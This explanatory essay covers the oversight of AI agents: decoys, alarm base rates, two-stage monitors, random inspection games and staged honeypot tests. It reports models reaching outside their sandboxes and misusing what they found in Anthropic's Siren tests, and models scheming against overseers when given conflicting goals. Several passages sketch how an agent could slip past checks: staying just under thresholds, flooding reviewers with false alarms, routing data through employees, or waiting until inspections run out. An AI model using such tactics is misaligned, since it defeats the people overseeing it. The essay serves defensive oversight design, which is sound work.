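Disclosing decoys can also make honest agents worse at their work. In the RedHerring test, a warning made the model miss real weaknesses in code that contained no decoys. A billing agent told only that "some records are false" might likewise start doubting genuine customers. The company could avoid this by telling its agents that it plants decoys, but never in files that their tasks require. The statement would be true, and it would give an intruder little help, because the real passwords an intruder wants are also outside those files.

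## Setting alarms that stay rare enough to act on

Some misconduct never touches a decoy, such as when the billing agent e-mails customer records. To catch it, overseers need a monitor that checks everyday work. Nearly all of that work is harmless, so even a monitor that rarely flags a harmless action can raise many more false alarms than real ones.

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and, by mistake, 0.1% of the harmless ones. That makes 9 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. At ten minutes each, one day's alarms take about 168 hours to review. If the company has time to review only 50 a day and picks them at random, it will catch about 4.5% of the harmful actions, or roughly one every two days, even though the monitor flags 90% of them.

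### Bayes' rule

The *base rate* is the share of all actions that are in fact harmful, before any alarm is considered. Here it is 10 in a million. Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the monitor's two error rates: the chance that an alarm is real equals the share of actions that are both harmful and flagged, divided by the share of all actions that are flagged. Writing H for a harmful action, A for an alarm and P(H | A) for the chance of H given A,

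P(H | A) = P(H) P(A | H) / [P(H) P(A | H) + P(not H) P(A | not H)]

For the company's monitor, this is

0.00001 × 0.9 / (0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.9%

This is easy to confuse with P(A | H), the 90% chance that the monitor flags a harmful action. Confusing the two is called the *base-rate fallacy* because it ignores the base rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives a medical example. If a test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

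The rule is simpler in odds. The odds that a flagged action is harmful equal the odds before the alarm times the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate. For this monitor the ratio is 0.9 / 0.001, or 900, which turns odds of 1 to 99,999 into about 1 to 111. Perfect detection would raise the ratio only to 1,000. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current value would raise the ratio to 9,000 and the odds to about 1 to 11.

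Axelsson drew the same conclusion about detecting intruders on computer networks. He imagined a small office whose computers log 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector catches both and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000, it raises two real alarms and one false one. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms, and only 2% of its alarms are real. Several detectors tested by then had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than Axelsson's target of one in 100,000.

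Those detectors are long out of date, but the problem gets worse as systems grow. CS 161's *Intrusion Detection*, a chapter from a Berkeley course textbook, considers a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. With 1,000 requests a day, five of them attacks, it raises about one false alarm a day. With ten million requests and the same five attacks, it raises about 10,000. A company that gives its agents more work will likewise get more false alarms from a monitor that used to be manageable.

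### Why people ignore alarms

Axelsson knew of no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate. Studies of operators in settings such as power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most people would lose all faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. He also cited old security lore that a burglar should tamper with an alarm during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. An AI agent might not have to wait for such a moment, because it could set off harmless alarms until reviewers stopped looking closely.

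People also tire of approving actions that are nearly always fine. In early 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, still asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users approve actions without paying much attention. Asking a person about every action gives less protection than it appears to.

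### A second check

The company can send its 1,009 alarms to a second monitor before any person sees them. Suppose the second monitor also catches 90% of harmful actions but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the first monitor's, it keeps 8 of the 9 real alarms and 10 of the 1,000 false ones. Reviewers then spend three hours a day on 18 alarms, nearly half of which are real. The second monitor can be slow and expensive because it reads only one action in a thousand.

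The second check lowers the chance of flagging a harmful action from 90% to 81%. Its benefit depends on the two monitors making different mistakes about harmless work. If both mistake the nightly backup for theft, that false alarm remains. If the second monitor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, 500 remain and fewer than 2% of alarms are real. It helps to give the second monitor information the first one lacked, such as the customer's original request.

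Claude Code's auto mode, now the default on several of Anthropic's plans, replaces most requests for approval with a two-stage check of this kind. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real tool calls, the commands an agent sends to other programs. According to gu-log (2026), the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of them and the full process 0.4%. At that rate, a million harmless actions would still produce 4,000 false alarms, far too many for people to review. But auto mode blocks flagged actions without calling a reviewer, so a false alarm is much less disruptive.

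Fatigue also doesn't affect a program. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the share of actions auto mode blocked stayed flat regardless of session length. Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in flagged sessions from May and June 2026, and concluded that auto mode probably leads to fewer harmful actions than manual approval. This is moderate evidence, since Anthropic was judging its own product and users who choose auto mode may give their agents different work.

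OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents shows that alerts can be rare enough for people to read. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of agent sessions over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or six or seven a day. Many came from staff testing the system, and none reached the highest severity. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, but this only tests it on misconduct that somebody had noticed. It also ran after the agent had acted, so an alert could come too late to prevent harm.

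Waiting is another way to get more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies for responding to a detector's signals, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Waiting is reasonable when losses build up slowly, but it gives a fast agent time to finish. Holding the suspicious action while the second monitor reads it keeps the agent from finishing in the meantime.

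### How fraud teams decide what to investigate

Banks and online shops have faced the same problem for decades. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Union's banking regulator (EBA) and the euro area's central bank (ECB), counts 17.06 million fraudulent card payments out of 111.05 billion in 2024. That is a base rate of about one in 6,500, much higher than the company's one in 100,000. If the company's first monitor checked those payments, about 12% of its alarms would be real, but it would raise 111 million false ones a year.

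Fraud teams cope partly by ranking cases. Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, describe giving each account or transaction a *suspicion score*, which is higher when the activity is more unusual or more like past fraud. Investigators start with the highest scores and those that have suddenly risen. The score depends partly on what is normal for the customer. Some people use one card only for petrol, so a jewellery purchase on that card is suspicious even if it would be ordinary for somebody else. Ranking would also help the company with time for only 50 reviews, because the 50 highest-scoring alarms should include more real ones than 50 chosen at random.

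The team also has to decide how suspicious a case must be before it is worth investigating. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, work this out for a system that Amazon uses to screen orders. Let v be the price of an order, s the chance that it is fraudulent, m the profit margin, and d the share of the price that Amazon loses if it lets a fraud through. An investigation costs c, and investigating an honest customer costs a further f in lost goodwill. Accepting the order earns vm(1 − s) − vds on average, while investigating it costs c + f(1 − s). Investigating is therefore the better choice when

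s > (vm + f + c) / (v(m + d) + f)

With a 10% margin, a 90% loss, a $5 investigation and $20 of lost goodwill (the dollar costs are illustrative), the thresholds are:

| Price of the order | Investigate if the chance of fraud is above |
|---|---|
| $50 | 43% |
| $500 | 14% |
| $5,000 | 10% |

Investigating a $500 order can thus be worthwhile even when the customer is six times more likely to be honest than not. False alarms are tolerable if they take little work to resolve and investigators keep taking them seriously. The number of investigators changes from month to month, so FraudFox prepares a range of good settings in advance.

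### Late answers and changing methods

Fraud teams improve their detectors by learning which past payments were fraudulent, but they often find out only when a customer complains weeks later. They may never learn whether a payment they blocked was fraudulent, because it never went through. Bolton and Hand add that some records are wrong, since unnoticed fraud stays on file as a legitimate payment.

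Fraudsters can change their methods before these answers arrive. In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) studied 16,140 payments from nine weeks at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. They included all 813 confirmed frauds but only a sample of honest payments. In the eighth week, a coordinated attack produced 206 small frauds. A periodically retrained model caught 9 percentage points more of them than a standard statistical model that was never updated. A language model that compared each payment with the user's recent history caught 38 points more than the never-updated model, although it had seen no confirmed examples of the attack.

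The same language model's catch rate on a separate set of high-value frauds was 16 points lower than the standard model's. Tan and colleagues fixed this by having a second language model study past mistakes and propose new rules. A simple program accepted a rule only if the results of earlier payments supported it. With these rules, the system's catch rate on the high-value frauds was 11 points higher than the standard model's. When the researchers instead let language models keep free-text notes on their mistakes, the models blocked far too many payments, between 15% and 41% depending on the model, compared with 5% to 9% without the notes. A company that lets an AI monitor learn from its misses should therefore test every change for false alarms too.

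*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that when fraudsters change their methods to imitate legitimate customers, payments can look normal overall while the detector gets worse. Fraudsters may also corrupt the records that the detector will learn from, before anyone knows which records to distrust.

Butler and colleagues noticed that fraudsters probe for the threshold and then gather just below it. FraudFox therefore learns most from confirmed cases near the threshold, with a weight that falls exponentially with distance. An AI agent could do the same as the fraudsters. If the company sets an alarm on requests for more than 500 customer records, the agent could ask for 499 at a time, so the company should also count the total records requested over a day across all copies of the agent.

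Fraudsters can also get an honest person to do the suspicious part. The EBA and ECB found that transfers that payers were tricked into making accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, up from 65% the year before. Stronger identity checks do little against this, because the account holder is making the payment. An agent uses the same method if it asks an employee to forward a spreadsheet that has customer records hidden in it.

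Total reported payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose 17% in 2024, to €4.2 billion. More recent figures cover only the euro area, where Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026) reports about 9 million fraudulent payments in the first half of 2025. That was roughly the same number as a year earlier, but their total value rose 6% to €1.7 billion.

### What carries over to AI

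Ranking, second checks and comparison with past behaviour should all help overseers of AI. The Coinbase study gives particularly good evidence for comparison with past behaviour. When Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, saw only the current payment, the share of frauds it caught was 22 points lower than the standard model's. When it also saw the user's recent payments, the share was 5 points higher than the standard model's. A monitor for a billing agent also needs to see the whole session, because reading one customer's record is normal but reading four hundred in an hour probably isn't. Comparing an agent with other agents is less useful than comparing bank customers with each other, because copies of one model may all misbehave in the same way.

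Bolton and Hand write that a company can reduce fraud as far as it likes if it spends enough, so in practice it settles for a compromise. Overseers could accept a similar compromise for minor harms, such as an agent sometimes overwriting a file, but not for the worst ones, such as an agent deleting the only backups. Suppose a review costs $5 and prevents a loss of $10 million whenever the action is harmful. A review is then worthwhile if the chance of harm is above one in two million. Every action in the company's example exceeds that chance before any alarm, so by this calculation the company should review all million. No team can do this, so the company has to hold the few kinds of action that could cause such a loss until somebody approves them, or remove the agent's permission to take them.

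Overseers also have fewer cases to learn from. If a company knows of 10 harmful actions and its monitor flagged 9, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 56% to 99.7%. Staged misconduct can provide more examples, though a model may behave differently if it recognises the staging. Real cases may never come to light, because a flaw that an agent hides in a program may go unnoticed for years, whereas a customer who loses money complains. The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure, since the company has millions of harmless actions to test the monitor on.

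The base rate of AI misbehavior is also uncertain. It may be zero for one model and high for its successor, and an adaptive model could keep it at zero for months and then misbehave. Payment fraud changes too, but the fraud rate for card payments in Europe stayed close to 0.015% from 2022 to 2024.

### Choosing and combining alarms

Narrow tripwires, like Ranum's burglar alarms, suit cases where overseers can say exactly what legitimate work never involves. But CS 161 notes that somebody has to write rules for each application, and that an attacker can avoid them by behaving differently.

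Suppose 3 of the company's 10 harmful actions break its rule against requesting more than 500 records, and legitimate work breaks the rule twice a day. Suppose also that each harmful action is part of a separate attempt, that half of these attempts touch a decoy, and that honest work touches one once in ten million actions. The options then compare as follows:

| Alarm | Harmful actions caught, out of 10 | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
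|---|---|---|---|
| Broad monitor | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Broad monitor with second check | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| Tripwire | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Decoy | 5 | 0.1 | 98% |

The decoy is also the least sensitive to a wrong guess about the base rate. If only one action in ten million were harmful, a third of decoy alarms would still be real, compared with fewer than 1% of the alarms that pass both monitors.

For the billing agent, the company could put decoys in the password store, where a thief has to search, and a tripwire on large database requests. It would still need the broad monitor for outgoing mail. If these alarms worked independently, together they would catch 9.3 of the 10 harmful actions and raise about 12 false alarms a day. In practice they would probably catch fewer, since an agent careful enough to avoid the decoys is likely to avoid the tripwire too.

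The company can match its response to how reliable each alarm is. An alarm from a decoy is reliable enough to stop the agent's session automatically, while a flag from the first monitor justifies only a short hold on the action until the second monitor has checked it. Shutting down the model everywhere is far more disruptive and needs stronger evidence.

One alarm can also make others more informative. After an agent touches a decoy, the base rate of harmful actions for the rest of its session is higher than the usual one in 100,000. If one in ten of its actions is harmful, 99% of the first monitor's flags on that session will be real, whereas more than 99% of its flags on ordinary work are false. The company should keep a log of the flags that the second check dismissed so that reviewers can return to them after a decoy alarm.

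## Checking at random when not everything can be checked

Some misconduct can be found only when a person reads the whole case, for example by comparing a refund the billing agent granted with the customer's full payment history. If such a review takes 20 minutes and the agent closes 1,000 cases a day, reviewing them all would take 333 hours a day. The company can review a random sample instead. If a dishonest agent can't tell which cases are in the sample, it risks being caught in any case it handles dishonestly.

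### How many cases to inspect

Let a be the share of cases that the company inspects at random, and d the chance that an inspection finds misconduct when there is some. The chance of catching any one act of misconduct is then a × d. Misconduct stops paying once this chance reaches the break-even catch probability, G/(G + L), where G is what the model gains from success and L is what it loses if caught. The company therefore needs

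a × d ≥ G / (G + L)

which, after dividing by d, gives the required inspection rate:

a ≥ G / (d(G + L))

If an inspection finds 80% of misconduct, the rates are:

| Stakes for the model | Break-even catch probability | Share of cases to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Loss is nine times the gain | 10% | 12.5% |
| Loss equals the gain | 50% | 62.5% |
| Gain is four times the loss | 80% | 100% |
| Gain is nine times the loss | 90% | No rate is enough |

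In the first row, the company inspects 125 cases a day, which takes about 42 hours. In the last row, the formula gives 112.5%, so even inspecting every case would not deter the agent. It would still have a 20% chance of escaping detection, and with those stakes a 10% chance is enough to make misconduct worthwhile. If inspections found 95% of misconduct, inspecting 95% of cases would be enough, but that is nearly all of them. The company would do better to reduce the gain, for example by limiting the refunds the agent can grant without approval.

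The same reasoning applies to ticket checks on public transport, one of the cases in *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004). A passenger who buys a ticket pays the fare, and one who doesn't pays a fine if an inspector comes. Buying and not buying cost the same on average when the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine. With an illustrative €3 fare and €60 fine, that chance is 5%.

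Avenhaus found that Munich's actual figures roughly fitted this formula. In the model, the fines just cover the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. One explanation Avenhaus gives is that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before a check. An inspection rate that is right on average is too low for people who can see the inspection coming. The number of catches is also a poor measure of an inspection system, because if inspectors checked everybody, all passengers would pay, nobody would be caught and the fines would bring in nothing.

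### One patrol for two nights

Ordinary sampling theory assumes that the things being inspected don't react to the inspector. That is true of light bulbs but not of a government hiding missiles. Dresher (1962) studied this problem for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. An inspector may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as tremors that could be secret nuclear tests, and has to decide which ones. Such problems became known as *inspection games*. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), follows them from arms control into auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

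The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, describe the players as a customs inspector and a smuggler. Suppose the smuggler has two nights in which to bring in one cargo, and the inspector can patrol on only one of them. A patrol always catches a smuggler who crosses that night. The smuggler gains 1 by getting through, loses 1 if caught and gets 0 by staying at home, and can see whether the inspector went out on the first night. The smuggler's results then depend on what both do that night:

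| | Smuggler crosses on the first night | Smuggler waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector patrols on the first night | −1 | +1 (nobody patrols on the second night) |
| Inspector saves the patrol | +1 | 0 (crossing on the second night would fail) |

Any fixed plan fails, because if the inspector always patrols on the same night, whether the first or the second, the smuggler crosses on the other and gains 1.

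If the inspector patrols on the first night with probability x, crossing that night is worth (1 − x) − x, or 1 − 2x, to the smuggler. Waiting is worth x, because the smuggler gains by waiting only if the inspector has already used the patrol. Both are worth 1/3 when x is 1/3. The smuggler could get more than 1/3 by crossing at once if x were lower, or by waiting if x were higher, so 1/3 is the inspector's best choice. Patrolling at random cuts the smuggler's expected gain from 1 to 1/3.

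Tossing a coin would be worse, since the smuggler would wait and gain 1/2 on average. The inspector should usually save the patrol because an unused patrol deters smuggling on the second night. The smuggler's remaining gain comes entirely from seeing whether the inspector has used the patrol. If the smuggler couldn't see this, a coin toss would reduce the expected gain to zero on either night.

### Inspections that a model can count

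The problem persists in longer games. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a general solution. For one violation, n periods, m inspections and a loss equal to the gain, the violator can expect to gain

C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

where C(n, m) is again the number of ways to choose m things from n. Over ten periods this gives:

| Inspections | Violator's expected gain |
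|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.04 |

When the loss equals the gain and inspections never miss, the break-even formula implies that inspecting half the periods is enough. But here, five inspections in ten periods still leave the violator a gain of 0.20, because someone who keeps count can wait until few or no inspections are left. A company that reviews exactly 125 cases every day has the same weakness if its agent can find out how many reviews have been done.

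The remedy is to decide separately whether to inspect each case, with a 12.5% chance, so that no one can use past inspections to predict future ones. The workload would vary slightly from day to day, but on about 19 days in 20 the company would have between 104 and 146 cases to review. Von Stengel suggests something similar for treaties, which could set an overall frequency of inspection and a public method of drawing lots.

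Inspections don't always have to be unpredictable. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models a firm whose violation persists over time and which can report it voluntarily. If the inspector can't commit to random inspections, regular ones achieve the most compliance, although random inspections would do better if the inspector could commit to them. Similarly, a flaw that an agent hides in a program may still be there at an inspection the agent knew about in advance, but catching misconduct that leaves no lasting trace requires surprise inspections.

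A late inspection can also deter misconduct, even if it comes after the irreversible step and so doesn't count as a catch. Avenhaus considers a facility that faces one thorough inspection at the end of the year, and whose operator gains more from a violation the longer it goes undiscovered. If the penalty exceeds the gain from a full year of undetected violation, the operator has no reason to cheat, even without earlier inspections. Irreversible actions, such as deleting the only backups, still need approval beforehand.

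### What announcing the strategy gains

So far the inspector has counted a catch as a win. Most real inspectors would prefer that nobody tried. Suppose that an attempted crossing costs the inspector 1 if it succeeds and still costs 0.5 if the patrol stops it. Solving the two-night game with von Stengel's method gives:

| | No announcement | Announcement that the smuggler believes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a patrol on the first night | 1/3 | 1/3 |
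| Chance that the smuggler tries to cross on either night | 78% | 33% |
| Inspector's expected loss | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Smuggler's expected gain | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The inspector patrols equally often in both columns, so the announcement alone halves the loss. Without it, an inspector who expected the smuggler to stay at home on the first night would save the patrol for later, and a smuggler who foresaw this would cross. So in equilibrium the smuggler often tries to cross. An inspector who has publicly promised to let a roulette wheel decide when to patrol can't be tempted to save the patrol. If the announced chance of a patrol is exactly 1/3, the smuggler is indifferent between crossing and waiting, so the inspector can announce a slightly higher chance to make waiting the better choice.

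False alarms create the same temptation. In Avenhaus's model of arms control, they harm both the inspector and the inspected state. An inspector who was sure the state would comply would then prefer not to inspect, so full compliance can't last, but a credible announcement restores it.

A company that oversees AI agents is tempted to skip inspections whenever reviews have found nothing for months and the reviewers are needed elsewhere. It should therefore announce the inspection rate but keep each random draw secret until the agent has acted. The company could make the announcement believable by publishing the results of past draws, or by making the draws with a public source of random numbers that it can't influence.

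### Tax audits in Denmark

Tax authorities have tested whether the threat of a random check changes behaviour. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. In the first year, the authorities thoroughly audited a random half of the sample and did not audit the other half. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to people chosen at random from both halves.

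The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party also reported to the authorities, as an employer does with wages, but a substantial amount on income that only the taxpayer reported. Having been audited and receiving a letter each significantly affected how much self-reported income people declared the following year. Neither affected income that third parties reported, where there was hardly any evasion to deter.

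Higher tax rates increased evasion of tax on self-reported income, but this effect was small compared with their effect on legal ways of reducing tax. One possible reason follows from the formula for the inspection rate. If the fine is a multiple of the unpaid tax, a higher tax rate raises the gain from evasion and the loss from being caught in the same proportion, so the break-even probability does not change.

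This is good evidence about people, because the audits and letters were assigned at random. But audits measure only the evasion that auditors can find, and that limit matters for AI. A language model also won't remember an audit as a taxpayer does, unless its training, instructions or notes contain a record of it.

The contrast between self-reported income and income reported by employers is probably the most useful result for overseers. An agent's summary of its own work is like self-reported income, while the mail server's record of what the agent sent is like an employer's wage report. Wherever a separate system can record the facts, the company should automatically check every agent report against that record. It can then use its random reviews for matters that only the agent reports, such as why it granted a refund.

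### How nuclear inspectors choose their odds

Inspectors of nuclear material can't check everything either. In 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Its safeguards glossary explains how it decides what to look for and how hard. The IAEA starts with three quantities:

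- The *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of material from which somebody could make a bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium.
- The *conversion time* is how long it would take to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. It is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.
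- The *detection probability* is the required chance of noticing that one significant quantity has gone missing within a given period.

Analysts map the paths by which a state could acquire material for a weapon, without judging whether it intends to. They set a target for each path, such as a required detection probability, and then choose how often to inspect and how thoroughly. In the glossary's example, inspectors count the fresh fuel and check it closely enough to have a 50% chance of detecting a gross defect. Choosing these numbers takes a good deal of judgement. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reports that the agency's advisers first proposed values in 1977, as provisional guidelines, not requirements.

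A small sample can meet such a target if the violation has to affect many items. Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 1 kg of plutonium in each, so a thief has to empty eight of them to get 8 kg. If inspectors open eight containers at random, they have a 50% chance of finding at least one empty. Opening 25 raises the chance to 91%. But if a single container held all 8 kg, the chances would be only 8% and 25%.

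The company can work out how many stolen customer records would do serious harm, how soon the theft would become irreversible, and how likely it needs detection to be. Random review works well against an agent that would have to misuse hundreds of cases to do serious damage, but gives poor protection against one that needs only a single case.

### The model that waits

In the announced version of the inspection game, the violator behaves perfectly as long as any inspections remain. Von Stengel shows that once they have run out, it violates in every remaining period until it has done all it wanted to. An adaptive model could follow the same policy, so even after a thousand clean reviews, overseers can't tell whether a model is honest or waiting for the reviews to run out.

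Suppose the model would lose nine times as much if caught as it would gain if not, and the company inspects 15% of cases with inspections that find 80% of misconduct. The chance of a catch is 12%, just above the 10% needed to deter the model. After a clean year the company cuts the inspection rate to 5% to save money, and the chance of a catch falls to 4%. The model now gains from misconduct on average, and an average of 24 acts succeed before the company catches one. Taxpayers differ in how much risk they accept, so cheating would probably rise gradually as audits became rarer. Copies of one model may all have the same threshold, and would then all start misbehaving at the same time. The 24 acts could happen in an afternoon, before a reviewer had opened the first suspicious case.

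A larger prize, like a weaker check, raises the required inspection rate. If the company raises the agent's refund limit tenfold, the gain from a fraudulent refund may rise tenfold too, while the loss stays the same. The required rate then rises from 12.5% to 66%. If the limit rises fortyfold, no rate is enough. Von Stengel found that the inspector's best strategy doesn't change with the size of the prize if the penalty grows in proportion. Courts can scale fines this way, but a developer that can only retrain or withdraw a model imposes the same penalty for a small theft as for a large one.

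Still, the case for counting deterrence as a success is strong. In Avenhaus's model, the inspector's highest priority is to deter violations, and von Stengel notes that a violation means the inspection regime has failed, even if the inspector catches it. By that standard, a year without misconduct is the best possible result, whatever the reason for it. The company gets honest work from a model it may have no reason to trust, and its developers gain time to study the model and improve the checks. A company can also inspect an honest model without accusing it of anything. Officials have often complained that analysts treat states that signed a treaty as likely cheats. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that compliance is in a state's interest without working out what the state would gain or lose by cheating.

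The case against relying on deterrence is that it has to work for as long as the model is in use, while the company's trust in the model and the model's opportunities to misbehave both tend to grow. Deterrence also depends on the model's estimate of its chances of being caught, and on stakes that nobody can measure. An IAEA booklet on safeguards discusses assurance and deterrence under separate headings. Overseers of AI should also keep them apart, because deterrence can prevent misbehavior without giving any assurance about the model's aims.

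The company can count the harm it has avoided as a gain, but it shouldn't treat the clean record as a reason to inspect less or give the agent more power. The IAEA does reduce inspections at some facilities in states it has come to trust. It does so only after evaluating all the relevant information it has about the whole state, including any sign of undeclared material, so a good record at the inspected sites isn't enough.

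The company could adapt the design of the Danish experiment to test whether inspections deter its agents. It could randomly divide the agents' sessions into two groups, truthfully tell one that it inspects 20% of cases and the other that it inspects 2%, and compare how often inspections find misconduct in each. It should do this only with tasks where misconduct would cause little harm. If inspections find misconduct in 3% of the cases they cover in the 2% group and in none in the 20% group, the agents' good behaviour depends on the checks. Finding none in either group is much less informative, because a model waiting for a better opportunity wouldn't risk detection for a small gain.

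## Tempting a model in staged tests before release

Before releasing a model, developers can give it a tempting opportunity to misbehave in a simulated situation where doing so causes no harm. This is called a *staged test*, or honeypot evaluation. If the model takes the opportunity, the developers have caught the misbehaviour before release. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, partly because many models now recognise tests.

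### The five parts of a staged test

The table shows what a staged test needs, first for the billing agent and then for Siren, the Anthropic evaluation whose recordings the company used for its honeytoken replay. Pogorelec describes Siren's enclosure, and *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tasks and the bait.

| Part | Billing agent | Siren |
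|---|---|---|
| A believable task | Answer 30 customers' questions about invoices | Routine software development or maintenance |
| An opportunity to break a rule | A database password in a folder the agent can open but has no permission to use | A weakness in the sandbox |
| A motive | The full database would make several answers much quicker | A file, login or imitation internet service outside the sandbox that would help with the task |
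| A safe enclosure | A copy of the company's systems with invented customers | A second, hardened sandbox around the first, with no internet access |
| A recorded outcome | A log of every query, stored where the agent can't change it | A tripwire outside the inner sandbox |

Other tests check for different kinds of misconduct. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In it, the model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company and has a chance to sabotage research.

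### What Siren found

The weaknesses in Siren's 26 sandboxes include wrong settings and publicly known security flaws. Anthropic combined the sandboxes with different tasks and "tempters", such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure, to make more than 1,700 fixed scenarios. The model never has permission to leave the sandbox. Anthropic tested six Claude models on the same scenarios, without the safeguards in its products.

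*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) explains that Anthropic counted separately whether a model tried to reach something outside the sandbox, whether it used what was there, and whether it did so without any reasonable claim to permission. Anthropic calls the last "misaligned use". Mythos 5 did it in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. For Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models, the share was between 0.6% and 1.6%, or roughly 10 to 27 scenarios per model.

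These figures are the share of runs in which models fell for the honeypot, according to Wired's report, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026). Escape rates were higher, and even the newest models reached outside their sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Which figure matters depends on the harm. An agent that finds a password outside its sandbox and leaves it alone has done the company little harm, but one that finds confidential medical records may do harm just by reading them, so the escape rate is the relevant figure in that case.

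Anthropic also changed the scenarios to see what made models reach outside. Faisal gives these results:

| Change | Effect on how often models reached outside |
|---|---|
| Name the type of sandbox and list six rules about its limits | 68% to 96% less often |
| Remove text that gives the model broad authority over its machine or tells it to search thoroughly | Down 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models |
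| Give the model a tool for reporting weaknesses | Down 7 to 33 points |
| Remove deadlines and warnings about the cost of failure | A change of at most 6 points |

One of the six rules required the model to stop and say so when a task needed something it had not been given. When Anthropic combined the rules and the reporting tool with auto mode, which checks each action before it runs, models reached outside in at most 3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

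These improvements are easy to make, and any company that runs agents in a sandbox should copy them. They also suggest that many of the models left the sandbox because their instructions were vague. But written rules help only if a model is disposed to follow them, and they would probably do little to restrain a model pursuing its own goals outside the sandbox.

### Giving models a goal to pursue

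The only motive in Siren is to finish the task. In *AutoHoney*, the Google DeepMind study that gave models conflicting goals, a model asked to tidy up code might disable a monitoring program while doing so. The researchers varied the scenarios by hand and tested several leading models to see which factors increased misconduct.

Three factors strongly predicted it: whether the model had a conflicting goal, how intense the threat was, and how broad the model's task was. Urgency had little effect, even though people often cut corners when they are short of time. This agrees with Siren's result for deadlines and cost warnings. On this evidence, test designers should devote more of their scenarios to broad tasks and loosely worded permissions.

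The content of the goal hardly mattered. Models schemed substantially to promote mechanical pencils, just as they did to promote environmental causes and library funding. This could mean that even a trivial goal is enough to make a model scheme against its overseers. It could also mean that models treat a goal in their instructions as an order, without caring about the goal itself, which is a more ordinary failing.

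The results therefore show what models do once they have a conflicting goal, but not how often training gives them one. They are still useful to a company whose agents read documents from outsiders, because some of the goals came from planted documents.

### When training resembles the test

Oscar O'Rahilly, who helped develop Siren, told Wired that Anthropic had added training to discourage its newest models from breaking rules during agentic tasks. The training included examples to imitate and rewards for good behaviour in practice environments. O'Rahilly thought this could be a driving factor in the newest models' improvement over earlier ones, and also suggested that smarter models reason better about whether to give in to temptation. According to 杨, Anthropic has not fully established the cause.

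Training a model to respect the limits of its sandbox is a good idea, but it makes a test of those limits harder to interpret. Suppose the training cuts misconduct from 26% to 1% in situations like those it covered, but only to 15% elsewhere. A test that used only familiar situations would measure a misconduct rate of 1%, even though the rate would be 15% for a company that used the model for something different. The same problem arises whenever developers train a model to avoid misconduct that a test has caught.

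Some evidence suggests that the improvement extends beyond Siren. In a separate evaluation with more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5 used material from outside its sandbox 39% of the time, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5. But that evaluation also tested sandbox escapes, so the same training may have covered both.

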